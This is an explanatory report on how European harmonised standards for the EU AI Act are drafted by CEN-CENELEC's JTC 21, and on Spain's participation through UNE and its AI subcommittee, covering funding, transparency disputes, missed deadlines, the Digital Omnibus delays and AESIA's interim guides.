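# Spain's part in the European standards for the EU AI Act

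## The Commission's request and the legal effect of a standard

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed product requirements concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, where a failure can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks and data quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The Act gives little engineering detail on how to do this.

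Much of the detail for the EU AI Act is to come from European standards, which are technical documents that experts agree on by consensus and anyone may buy and apply. A committee called JTC 21 is writing them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. European countries take part through their national standards bodies. Spain's is the Asociación Española de Normalización (UNE).

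### Why the Act leaves the detail to standards

This division of labour is older than the AI Act. Since 1985, under the New Approach policy, EU legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The laws on toys and machinery work this way, but most EU laws on digital technology, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, do not. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act's different approach back to European product safety rules.

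Accuracy shows why legislators might leave the detail to standards. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. No single figure could suit both a system that ranks job applicants and one that controls a power grid, and any figure in the law would soon be out of date. A standard can instead specify how a provider chooses a measure of accuracy, tests the system against it and declares the result. The Commission asked for roughly that. It also warned the drafters that "accuracy" in the Act means the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and that statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of this.

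The drawback is that private organisations write much of the practical content of a public law. This troubles few people when the law covers toys, but it has drawn more criticism for AI, where the content bears on discrimination and other fundamental rights.

### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the organisations are CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. The development of their draft standard on logging shows how the system works.

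Article 12 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events while they run. It leaves the standard to specify which events to record and in what form. The Commission therefore included record-keeping in its standardisation request, the formal order that starts work on a standard. CEN and CENELEC could have declined the request but accepted it.

Experts in JTC 21 then write the draft. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors", without a vote. The Commission counted seven of them in its reply to the Ombudsman, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law and point out text that would fail a later review, but do not write the draft.

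Once the draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC open it to public enquiry under the prefix prEN. National standards bodies run the consultation in their own countries, where anyone may comment, and cast the national votes. A second, formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI drafts could skip it after a positive enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard (EN).

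At that point the logging standard would be finished and on sale, and it would still have no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission first has to assess it. For AI the Commission has chosen to do this with its own staff, supported by its Joint Research Centre, although it can also hire outside consultants for such reviews. The reviewers work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC:

- The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices.
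- Its tests must be reproducible.
- It must neither reinterpret the law nor repeat it unsuitably.
- Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and not the company or its competence.

The last criterion sits a little oddly with the AI request, since one of the standards on order is about companies' quality management.

If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This step, called citation, gives the standard its legal effect. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be cited. According to the Digital Policy Alert database, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October. During those three months, a provider gained no legal benefit from following the standard, even in full.

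A provider that applies a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its published answers to common questions, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because public authorities must disprove conformity. The presumption can therefore be rebutted. It is also limited to the requirements the standard covers, so applying the logging standard creates no presumption about human oversight. Every harmonised standard must include an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out.

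Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance by other means. But that provider must build a separate argument for each requirement and persuade an authority that has no duty to presume compliance, which is likely to be more expensive for a small company. In practice, the standards will therefore probably feel less voluntary, which is the main reason it matters who writes them.

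Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection if they think it does not fully satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Spain's government can therefore challenge a standard independently of UNE's vote, but only once the standard is finished.

### When a standard becomes part of the law

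The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since its *James Elliott Construction* judgment of 2016. It ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, relied on both rulings in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The group asked for the affiliations of the experts who draft the AI standards, and for the minutes and working documents of their committees.

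The Commission answered in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of the law, and the Commission must refuse to release them where that would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a coherent reading of the judgments, but it gives the public a right to see the text only once the text has stopped changing. The public enquiry only partly makes up for that, since it opens a draft to comment without showing who argued for what.

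The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed. For now, the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation, which limits what outsiders can learn about any one country's part in the work.

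### The request of 2023 and its replacement in 2025

The Commission issued its request, which standards bodies know as M/593 (iTeh Standards, *M/593*), on 22 May 2023. The AI Act did not become law until more than a year later, so CEN and CENELEC had to begin work on the standards while legislators were still changing its text. The original deadline was April 2025.

The request covered ten subjects. The table pairs them with the articles of the final Act that they support.

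| Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record-keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, mainly the one on quality management.

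With the Act in force, the Commission formally repealed its 2023 decision, M/593, and replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which standards bodies number M/613. The new decision keeps the same ten subjects. Catalogues such as iTeh Standards' *M/613* list it as an amendment to M/593, and people in the field usually call it an amendment too.

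The main change was that the drafters now had a fixed legal text to work from. For most subjects, the Commission's short instruction is that the standard must "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant article. Definitions in a standard must not contradict those in the Act, and if they differ without contradicting them, the Act's prevail. The Act defines "risk", for instance, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

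The Commission also allows CEN and CENELEC to adopt texts from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, only where these are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act. Under that condition, it has already judged ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks after the decision. It seemed unrealistic, since CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays as early as September 2024. The secretariat of JTC 21 gave the date as August 2026 in a presentation to national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but the decision gives 2025 for both the standards and the final report. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC missed both the April and August 2025 deadlines.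 The request expires on 28 February 2027, and until then the two organisations must send the Commission a progress report every three months.

In a recital that directly concerns national governments, the Commission wrote that public authorities should take part at every stage of drafting, so that objections come early rather than after a standard is finished.

### JTC 21 and its national members

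CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 on artificial intelligence in June 2021, two years before the request. Its secretary works at Danish Standards, the national standards body. Many of the committee's participants, who come from more than 20 countries, are new to writing standards.

Working groups draft the standards. Working Group 1 hosts the forums on strategy, technical coherence between the standards, and inclusiveness. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it is central to much of the AI Act work. It is chaired by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents smaller companies. The committee is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together. This document will not be a harmonised standard, and its entry in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture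 of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that it will carry no presumption of conformity.

Who the experts work for is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the committee dominated by a few large companies. The Commission points to a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the Commission holds no official statistics of its own and "independents" may well include consultants with industry clients, whose disclosure was one of the complainant's demands.

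The committee's internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC are associations of 34 such bodies, according to Euronews (2025). An engineer in Seville who wants to work on the logging standard has to apply through UNE to join JTC 21. A few European associations, including Small Business Standards, have their own representatives in the committee, but the national votes belong to the national bodies.

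### UNE and AENOR

UNE is a private, non-profit association and the Spanish member of CEN, CENELEC, ISO and IEC. Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, each member state notifies its national standards body to the Commission. The Spanish government recognises that body under the Industry Act of 1992 and Royal Decree 2200/1995. This gives UNE a public function, much like its private counterparts in Germany and France. Its name is also the prefix of Spanish standards, so "a UNE" in Spanish usually means a standard.

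People often confuse UNE with AENOR because they were one organisation until the end of 2016. An association called AENOR developed Spain's standards and certified companies against them. When it split the two activities in January 2017, the association kept the standards work and took the name UNE, while a separate company took over certification and kept the better-known name, AENOR.

Today AENOR audits organisations, issues certificates and sells the texts of standards. It has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, so a Spanish company that wants to change a draft must go to UNE. AENOR and its competitors can audit whether a company follows the finished standard. A certificate from such an audit may be useful evidence under the AI Act, but the presumption of conformity comes from applying a cited standard and does not require a certificate.

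## How Spanish experts and positions reach the committee

Spain takes part in JTC 21 through CTN-UNE 71/SC 42, a UNE subcommittee on artificial intelligence and big data. It is a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of a European or international committee and prepares the country's comments and votes. A Spanish company, ministry or university that wants to change a draft AI standard normally starts there.

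### A subcommittee older than JTC 21

UNE announced the subcommittee in November 2019, a year and a half before JTC 21 was created, at a conference on AI standards that it held with the government's digital secretariat. UNE's *España participará en el desarrollo de estándares internacionales de IA* (2019) states that the purpose was to give Spanish interests a direct influence on international standards. Interested organisations had about two weeks to get in touch by email. The subcommittee has the same number as SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and now follows both SC 42 and JTC 21.

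By April 2025 the subcommittee had 136 experts from 58 organisations, according to UNE (2025). UNE said only that the organisations came from "all sectors", so it is unclear how many of the experts come from technology companies, hospitals or consumer groups. AI is a small part of UNE's work. *La revista de la normalización española* (2025), UNE's magazine, reports 200 active technical committees and more than 13,000 experts, about 1% of whom are on the AI subcommittee.

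The same issue profiles UNE's railway committee, which gives an idea of how a mirror committee operates. Public authorities, companies, universities, laboratories and users share its 40 seats. Its chair is Ignacio Meana Martínez of Adif, the state company that manages the rail network, and an industry association provides the secretary. Meana Martínez writes openly of defending national interests and influencing European standards, which is probably what most mirror committees are for.

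### From a company's comment to a national vote

Suppose that an engineer at a recruitment software company in Seville thinks the draft on logging would force small providers to store too much data. The route has four steps:

1. The company joins CTN-UNE 71/SC 42 through UNE and names the engineer as its expert.
2. UNE can appoint the engineer to the JTC 21 working group that is writing the draft.
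3. When the draft goes to public enquiry, the company proposes a comment to the subcommittee. The other members may agree, change it or reject it.
4. The subcommittee settles Spain's comments and its vote, and UNE submits them.

The second step is optional, but probably where the engineer can achieve most, because the working group discusses the text while it is still open to change. A company that waits for the enquiry must first persuade the other Spanish members, some of whom may be competitors or may want more logging. It must then hope that the working group accepts a comment from one country among many.

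UNE's vote counts for more than most because CEN and CENELEC weight national votes by population when they decide on a European standard. Spain has about 49 million inhabitants, roughly 11% of the EU's 450 million and about 8% of the population of all 34 CEN and CENELEC countries, which include Turkey and the United Kingdom. With either share, UNE needs support from other members to approve or block a draft.

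### Spanish experts with a documented role

The JTC 21 membership list is on an internal platform, so the names of Spanish experts become public mostly through other sources. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports European experts in standards work, has named one of them, Monica Cerdan-Chiscano of the Open University of Catalonia. Cerdan-Chiscano works on cognitive accessibility, which concerns whether people can understand and use a system, including people with cognitive disabilities, neurodivergent people and older people.

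According to StandICT.eu's *Monica Cerdan-Chiscano*, the contribution goes mainly to revisions and ballot discussions in CTN-UNE 71/SC 42, and from there to JTC 21 and the international committee. It concerns two European drafts in particular:

- **prEN 18283**, on managing bias.
- **prEN 18229-1**, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

The proposal includes a common set of terms, candidate indicators, evaluation methods and a way of logging that protects privacy. For example, a benefits office might use an AI system that explains its decisions in writing. If many applicants repeatedly ask for the same explanation, the office could tell from the logs that it is hard to follow, without needing to record anyone's diagnosis. The proposal also includes a toolkit for small companies, with checklists based on the AI Act and the emerging standards.

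This shows what a single expert can bring to a committee, since a group of software engineers might easily treat "transparency" as a matter of what to display and forget whether the reader can follow it. But StandICT.eu describes what the work should achieve, not text that JTC 21 has accepted.

Some other Spaniards have public roles close to the committee's work. José Antonio Jiménez Caballero coordinates digitalisation at UNE and wrote its magazine's account of the AI standards. Javier García, UNE's director general, was a vice-president of ISO in April 2025, a post that gives Spain a say in managing the organisation whose texts JTC 21 often takes as a starting point. Neither is a drafting role in a JTC 21 working group.

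European Commission staff in Seville do not speak for Spain or answer to CTN-UNE 71/SC 42, even if they are Spanish. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which has a large site in the city and has helped the Commission monitor the AI standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC treated the centre's representatives as a "European Institutional Stakeholder".

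A Spanish expert could also reach JTC 21 through a European association. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. A Spanish union or consumer organisation that is outnumbered at the national level could use this route, although this route carries no national vote.

### Who pays for the work

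Spain's industry ministry, the Ministerio de Industria y Turismo, pays part of UNE's costs. Its *Real Decreto 724/2026, de 9 de septiembre* provides for three direct grants, including one to UNE. The February draft of the decree, *Real Decreto por el que se regula la concesión directa de subvenciones*, set UNE's grant at €1.5 million. The ministry repeated the figure in its impact assessment, *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto*, and added that it had supported UNE since 1994.

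Under the draft, UNE could spend the money on:

- membership fees for European and international standards organisations
- encouraging its technical committees to take part in international work
- support for committees that write general standards
- the secretariats it runs itself, and new areas of work

None of this is specific to AI. If UNE divided €1.5 million evenly among its 200 committees, each would get €7,500, before any membership fees. For comparison, the European Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields.

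The draft lists costs such as fees, UNE's own staff and outside services, but has no specific item for the experts' time. Employers presumably pay for most of that time, unless a scheme such as StandICT.eu supports the expert. This favours organisations that can spare someone for months of meetings, which is easier for a large software company than for a ten-person start-up or a patients' association, whatever the formal rules on who may join.

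UNE also has to finance more than eight months of work before it has legal certainty about the grant. The 2026 decree appeared on 10 September, although the draft covered spending from 1 January. The government had adopted the previous year's equivalent, the Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *Real Decreto 812/2025, de 16 de septiembre* (2025), at almost the same time of year.

### Positions on the public record

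Spain's clearest published agenda concerns energy. In January 2025, UNE described a working group within the AI subcommittee that was writing national specifications for measuring the energy efficiency of AI systems. The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the digital ministry, led the group. It had 63 experts from 29 organisations, a large number for a subcommittee that had 136 experts three months later.

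The government wanted to use the specifications as the technical basis for a quality seal for environmentally sustainable AI models. UNE also suggested they could be a basis for later European standards. Companies that already held the Spanish seal would then find it easier to meet the AI Act's future requirements on reporting energy use.

This strategy is sensible because a committee starting work on a new subject often looks for an existing text, and a country that can offer one has a head start. But energy use is not among the ten subjects of the Commission's request, so the project gives Spain little influence over the standards for high-risk systems. It also occupies experts who might otherwise have worked on those standards.

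On the high-risk standards, the published views are more general. Jiménez Caballero wrote in the same issue that JTC 21 was relying mostly on standards from the ISO and IEC committee, to align European requirements with international ones. He presented this as a description of the work, not as a Spanish demand. Still, relying on international standards is a natural position for UNE, whose AI subcommittee began as a way to take part in the international work. The Commission has been more cautious about international texts, as its 2025 request shows.

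David de Francisco Marcos, whose job at SEDIA included AI regulation, wrote a column for that issue. He called technical standardisation one of the most significant challenges in implementing the Act, because it needed so many standards, and considered the national and European standards bodies indispensable.

Cerdan-Chiscano's accessibility work is closer to a technical position on particular drafts, but it is one expert's proposal and would become a Spanish position only if the subcommittee adopted it. None of these sources describes how Spain wanted to change a specific clause.

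### How outsiders can comment

People in Spain can comment on a European draft without joining the subcommittee. Each month the industry ministry publishes a list of drafts in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE). UNE posts the drafts on its review website throughout the comment period. Public comments reach the committee through UNE.

The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, appeared in the Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *Resolución de 1 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), which the BOE published on 9 December. The ministry allowed 30 calendar days from the day after publication, so the deadline was 8 January 2026. The period included the Spanish public holidays of Christmas, New Year and Epiphany.

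The notice lists more than 100 drafts by code and title. prEN 18286 appears between a draft on citric acid for treating drinking water and one on measuring energy on board trains. Two other AI drafts, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, are at the end. A standards professional who checks the BOE every month would have found all three, but a charity that works on discrimination in hiring would probably have missed them unless someone had told it to look.

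The review website sorts drafts by subject and lists each one's responsible committee, closing date and origin. The origin matters because the subcommittee also writes purely Spanish documents. UNE's *Tecnología de la información (TI) en general* shows two of the subcommittee's drafts, both of Spanish origin, with a closing date of 8 November 2025. A comment on either would have influenced a national document but not, at least directly, a European standard.

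### Why Spain's comments stay out of view

Outsiders can read the draft and, later, the published standard, but they have little chance of finding out what Spain asked for in between. The rules of CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating bodies, and this would cover the comments that national members exchange in the committee. UNE can still explain its general views in its magazine, but outsiders cannot check its account against the committee's papers.

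Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman partly about this secrecy. The organisation wanted the European Commission to apply rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission rejected the comparison in February 2026. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs.

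That is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to disclosing them, because a company's engineer could declare their employer and keep their seat. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The Commission also said that its digital department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. Five officials in the department's AI Office had access to the JTC 21 folders on the internal platform, so the Commission could evidently see more of the committee's work than the public could. Their access is consistent with the Commission's statement, since the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

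The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards organisations.

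Her November decision was milder and found no maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent. She also made several suggestions. The Commission made its February arguments before this decision, so they are not a reply to it.

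If CEN and CENELEC opened their files, outsiders could learn which companies and institutions the Spanish experts in JTC 21 work for, and perhaps what they argued. But the discussions inside CTN-UNE 71/SC 42 could remain private, because the complaint concerned JTC 21 and its working groups, and the 58 Spanish organisations settle their differences at UNE before Spain's comments reach the European committee.

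## Why the standards are late and what applies meanwhile

EN 18286, on quality management, is still the only standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act. The others are late, and EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Meanwhile, Spanish providers have had to work from draft standards and the national supervisor's non-binding guides.

### Missed deadlines

When the first deadline came in April 2025, CEN and CENELEC were already telling journalists to expect the standards in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. That month, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also warned of delays in its newsletter on the committee's work, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), but still expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The quality management draft was the first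 to do so, at the end of October. By then, the Commission's second deadline of 31 August 2025 had also passed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set their own target of the last quarter of 2026. They will miss that too, at least for logging. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires. The Commission will probably have to extend the request or replace it again. The entry also shows that the draft reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date of 12 February 2025.

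The original deadline was very ambitious, though. The Commission had allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, while a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the 2012 standardisation regulation, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The law is meant to cut the average time for producing a requested standard to four years, set clearer deadlines, and clarify when the Commission may use its own specifications as a back-up. Four years from the May 2023 request would still end in May 2027, when the logging standard is due.

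### Why the work took so long

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has taken part in the standards work, attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards organisations, and the need for the committee to reach consensus among an unusually large and varied group. Smith also notes that the Commission asked for standards in some areas that had no international standard or established practice.

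The last cause probably matters most, because it left JTC 21 to write some of its central texts largely from scratch. A European committee can often adopt an ISO or IEC text with few changes. But JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported, and the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard.

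The standards also depend on one another. The logging draft takes its definitions of "harm" and "hazardous situation" from the risk management draft, and its definition of "traceability" from the quality management standard. It also relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was unfinished in May 2026. If the experts on risk management change a definition, the experts on logging may have to revise their text.

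The European Commission found basic problems of this kind in February 2025, two months before a deadline, when about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. It told the Ombudsman that the main issues were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that hundreds of experts from 35 countries take part in seeking consensus, and he describes heated arguments over working methods, participation rules and governance. A larger committee is slower, but shrinking it would have strengthened the complaint that a few companies dominate the work.

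Delays like this are also common outside AI. Smith suggests that cement is a little easier to standardize than AI, yet one cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade. Smith also cites radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the EU accepted a cybersecurity standard in 2025.

### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, intervened twice in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. This could have delayed the energy standards that Spain favours. But JTC 21's members had approved a project on AI's environmental impact by November, and the project was still on the committee's programme in July 2026.

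The boards took more controversial decisions on 14–16 October:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry.
- A draft that won a positive vote at the enquiry could go straight to publication, without the second, formal vote.

The second measure greatly reduces what a national comment can achieve. Suppose CTN-UNE 71/SC 42 agrees with the Seville recruitment company that the logging draft requires too much storage, and UNE submits the comment. Normally the working group would deal with it before the formal vote. Under the new procedure, if the draft passes the enquiry, CEN-CENELEC would address the comment only in the next version of the standard. Spain could still vote against the draft, but could block it only if enough other countries did the same.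 The people who write the text before the enquiry therefore gain influence.

Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take their concerns into account, but it does not give their arguments in detail. Smith sees a conflict between meeting the Act's timetable and producing sound standards with broad support.

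CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the European associations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and environmental groups. They added that the working groups would still see the drafts and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This is a fair answer to worries about the drafting group, but it is much less convincing on the skipped vote, because an open enquiry is worth less if comments cannot change the text before it takes effect.

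### EN 18286 from draft to citation

The quality management standard was the first to go through the process:

- **14 October 2025:** Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft.
- **30 October 2025:** CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry, which ran until 22 January 2026. The Spanish comment period announced in the BOE ended two weeks earlier.
- **11 June 2026:** A formal approval vote closed, according to the catalogue entry for the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
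- **July 2026:** CEN and CENELEC published the standard. Sources differ on the day. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July, and the catalogue gives 4 August.
- **14 October 2026:** The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The first standard apparently went to a formal vote, even though the boards had made it possible to skip one. The logging draft of May 2026 also suggests this, since it refers to the standard as "FprEN 18286", and the prefix "FprEN" is used for final drafts at the voting stage.

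The draft took exactly a year to go through the process after the working group's agreement. That is quick for a European standard, but this draft began with unanimous support, which the others may not have.

### The other requested standards

The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October 2026 that all the other standards were still in development. The table gives each standard's latest recorded stage as of December 2026. The standards' numbers and subjects come from a July list by Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

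| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German consultation ended 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | In development |
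| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language systems | In development, led by ISO and IEC |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The drafts on logging, risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) had reached the enquiry stage by the summer. National bodies do not all consult on the same dates. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July, while the German consultation only began on 11 September, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

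The committee has also rearranged the work. In November 2025, one draft part covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and a second covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, the first three subjects each had their own part, and the major standards on the Luxembourg list no longer included a general draft on robustness.

The split may help Cerdan-Chiscano's proposals on accessibility, which concerned the old combined draft. Whether people can understand a system's explanations falls mainly under the transparency part, which had no recorded enquiry yet, so there may still be time to influence it.

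### New dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk obligations were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, with only the quality management standard finished and not even that one cited. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date. Article 1(40) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement. This is a delay of 16 months.
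- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. This is a delay of 12 months.

The recitals give the late standards as one reason for the change. The other main reason is that member states were slow to set up the authorities that supervise the rules. The new dates are fixed, so the obligations will apply even if some standards are still missing.

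If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, a provider of hiring software will have about three months to use it before the obligations start. The standards for transparency and human oversight were behind the logging standard, so providers could have no time to use them before that date.

The delay will last much longer for some products. The Act applies to most systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the Seville company launches its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption probably helps less if the company often retrains or redesigns the software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has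 not changed.

The postponement affects only part of the Act. The Act's original bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its other rules since 2 August 2026.

The regulation records that the Council, where national governments vote, approved it on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't record how Spain voted. In the documents on standards, the closest thing to an official Spanish reaction is a promise the supervisor, AESIA, made in December 2025 to update its guidance once the Omnibus was approved. This shows that AESIA expected the change, but not that the government supported it.

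### What Spanish providers could use instead

The Commission could have filled the gap itself with "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts when suitable standards are missing. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any, but might issue guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

Providers can also buy the drafts. DIN sells the risk management draft in German and English from €173.40. The logging draft would require providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The Seville company could use this to estimate how much storage it needs, but according to the cover, the text may change without notice.

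Spain contributed a set of guides from AESIA, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial. They came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out new rules with the authorities before they apply. The participating companies, technical advisers, prospective supervisory authorities and a group of experts developed the guides together. The guides are not binding, and their stated purpose is to offer practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are available.

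The quality management guide, AESIA (2025), is dated 10 December 2025, one day after the BOE announced the draft of EN 18286 for comment. AESIA singles out that draft, prEN 18286, as an important technical reference that will set the quality management framework under the Act. But it builds the guide around the law, with thirteen sections that follow the thirteen elements Article 17 requires of a quality management system, from a compliance strategy to a clear division of responsibilities among staff.

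The guide uses a fictional company to show what each element could mean in practice and ends with a self-assessment questionnaire. Providers can choose the format of their documents, and one section covers adapting the system to the size of the organisation. That should suit small companies, especially since the Omnibus has extended simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

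A provider that follows the guide gets no presumption of conformity, and authorities in other countries have no duty to consider it. Within Spain the guide is probably more useful than its legal status suggests, because it shows how AESIA, the supervisor, reads the law, and AESIA would find it awkward to penalise a company for following AESIA's own advice.

Since October 2026, providers have been able to use EN 18286 for quality management instead. AESIA's guides on risk management and conformity assessment are likely to stay useful for longer, because no cited standard covers those areas yet.

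## How ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 become Spanish standards

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Spain without a Spanish law to bring it into force. So do the 2026 amendments, since the Parlamento Europeo y Consejo's *Ómnibus digital sobre IA* (2026) is also a regulation. A European standard such as EN 18286 becomes a Spanish standard only when UNE adopts it, in this case as UNE-EN 18286. This step is called national transposition, and in practice it mostly determines whether a Spanish company can read the standard in Spanish.

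### UNE's duty to adopt

Members of CEN and CENELEC must give each European standard the status of a national standard "without any alteration", according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, even if they voted against it. If CTN-UNE 71/SC 42 loses the argument about how much data the logging standard requires small providers to store, UNE will still have to adopt that standard in full.

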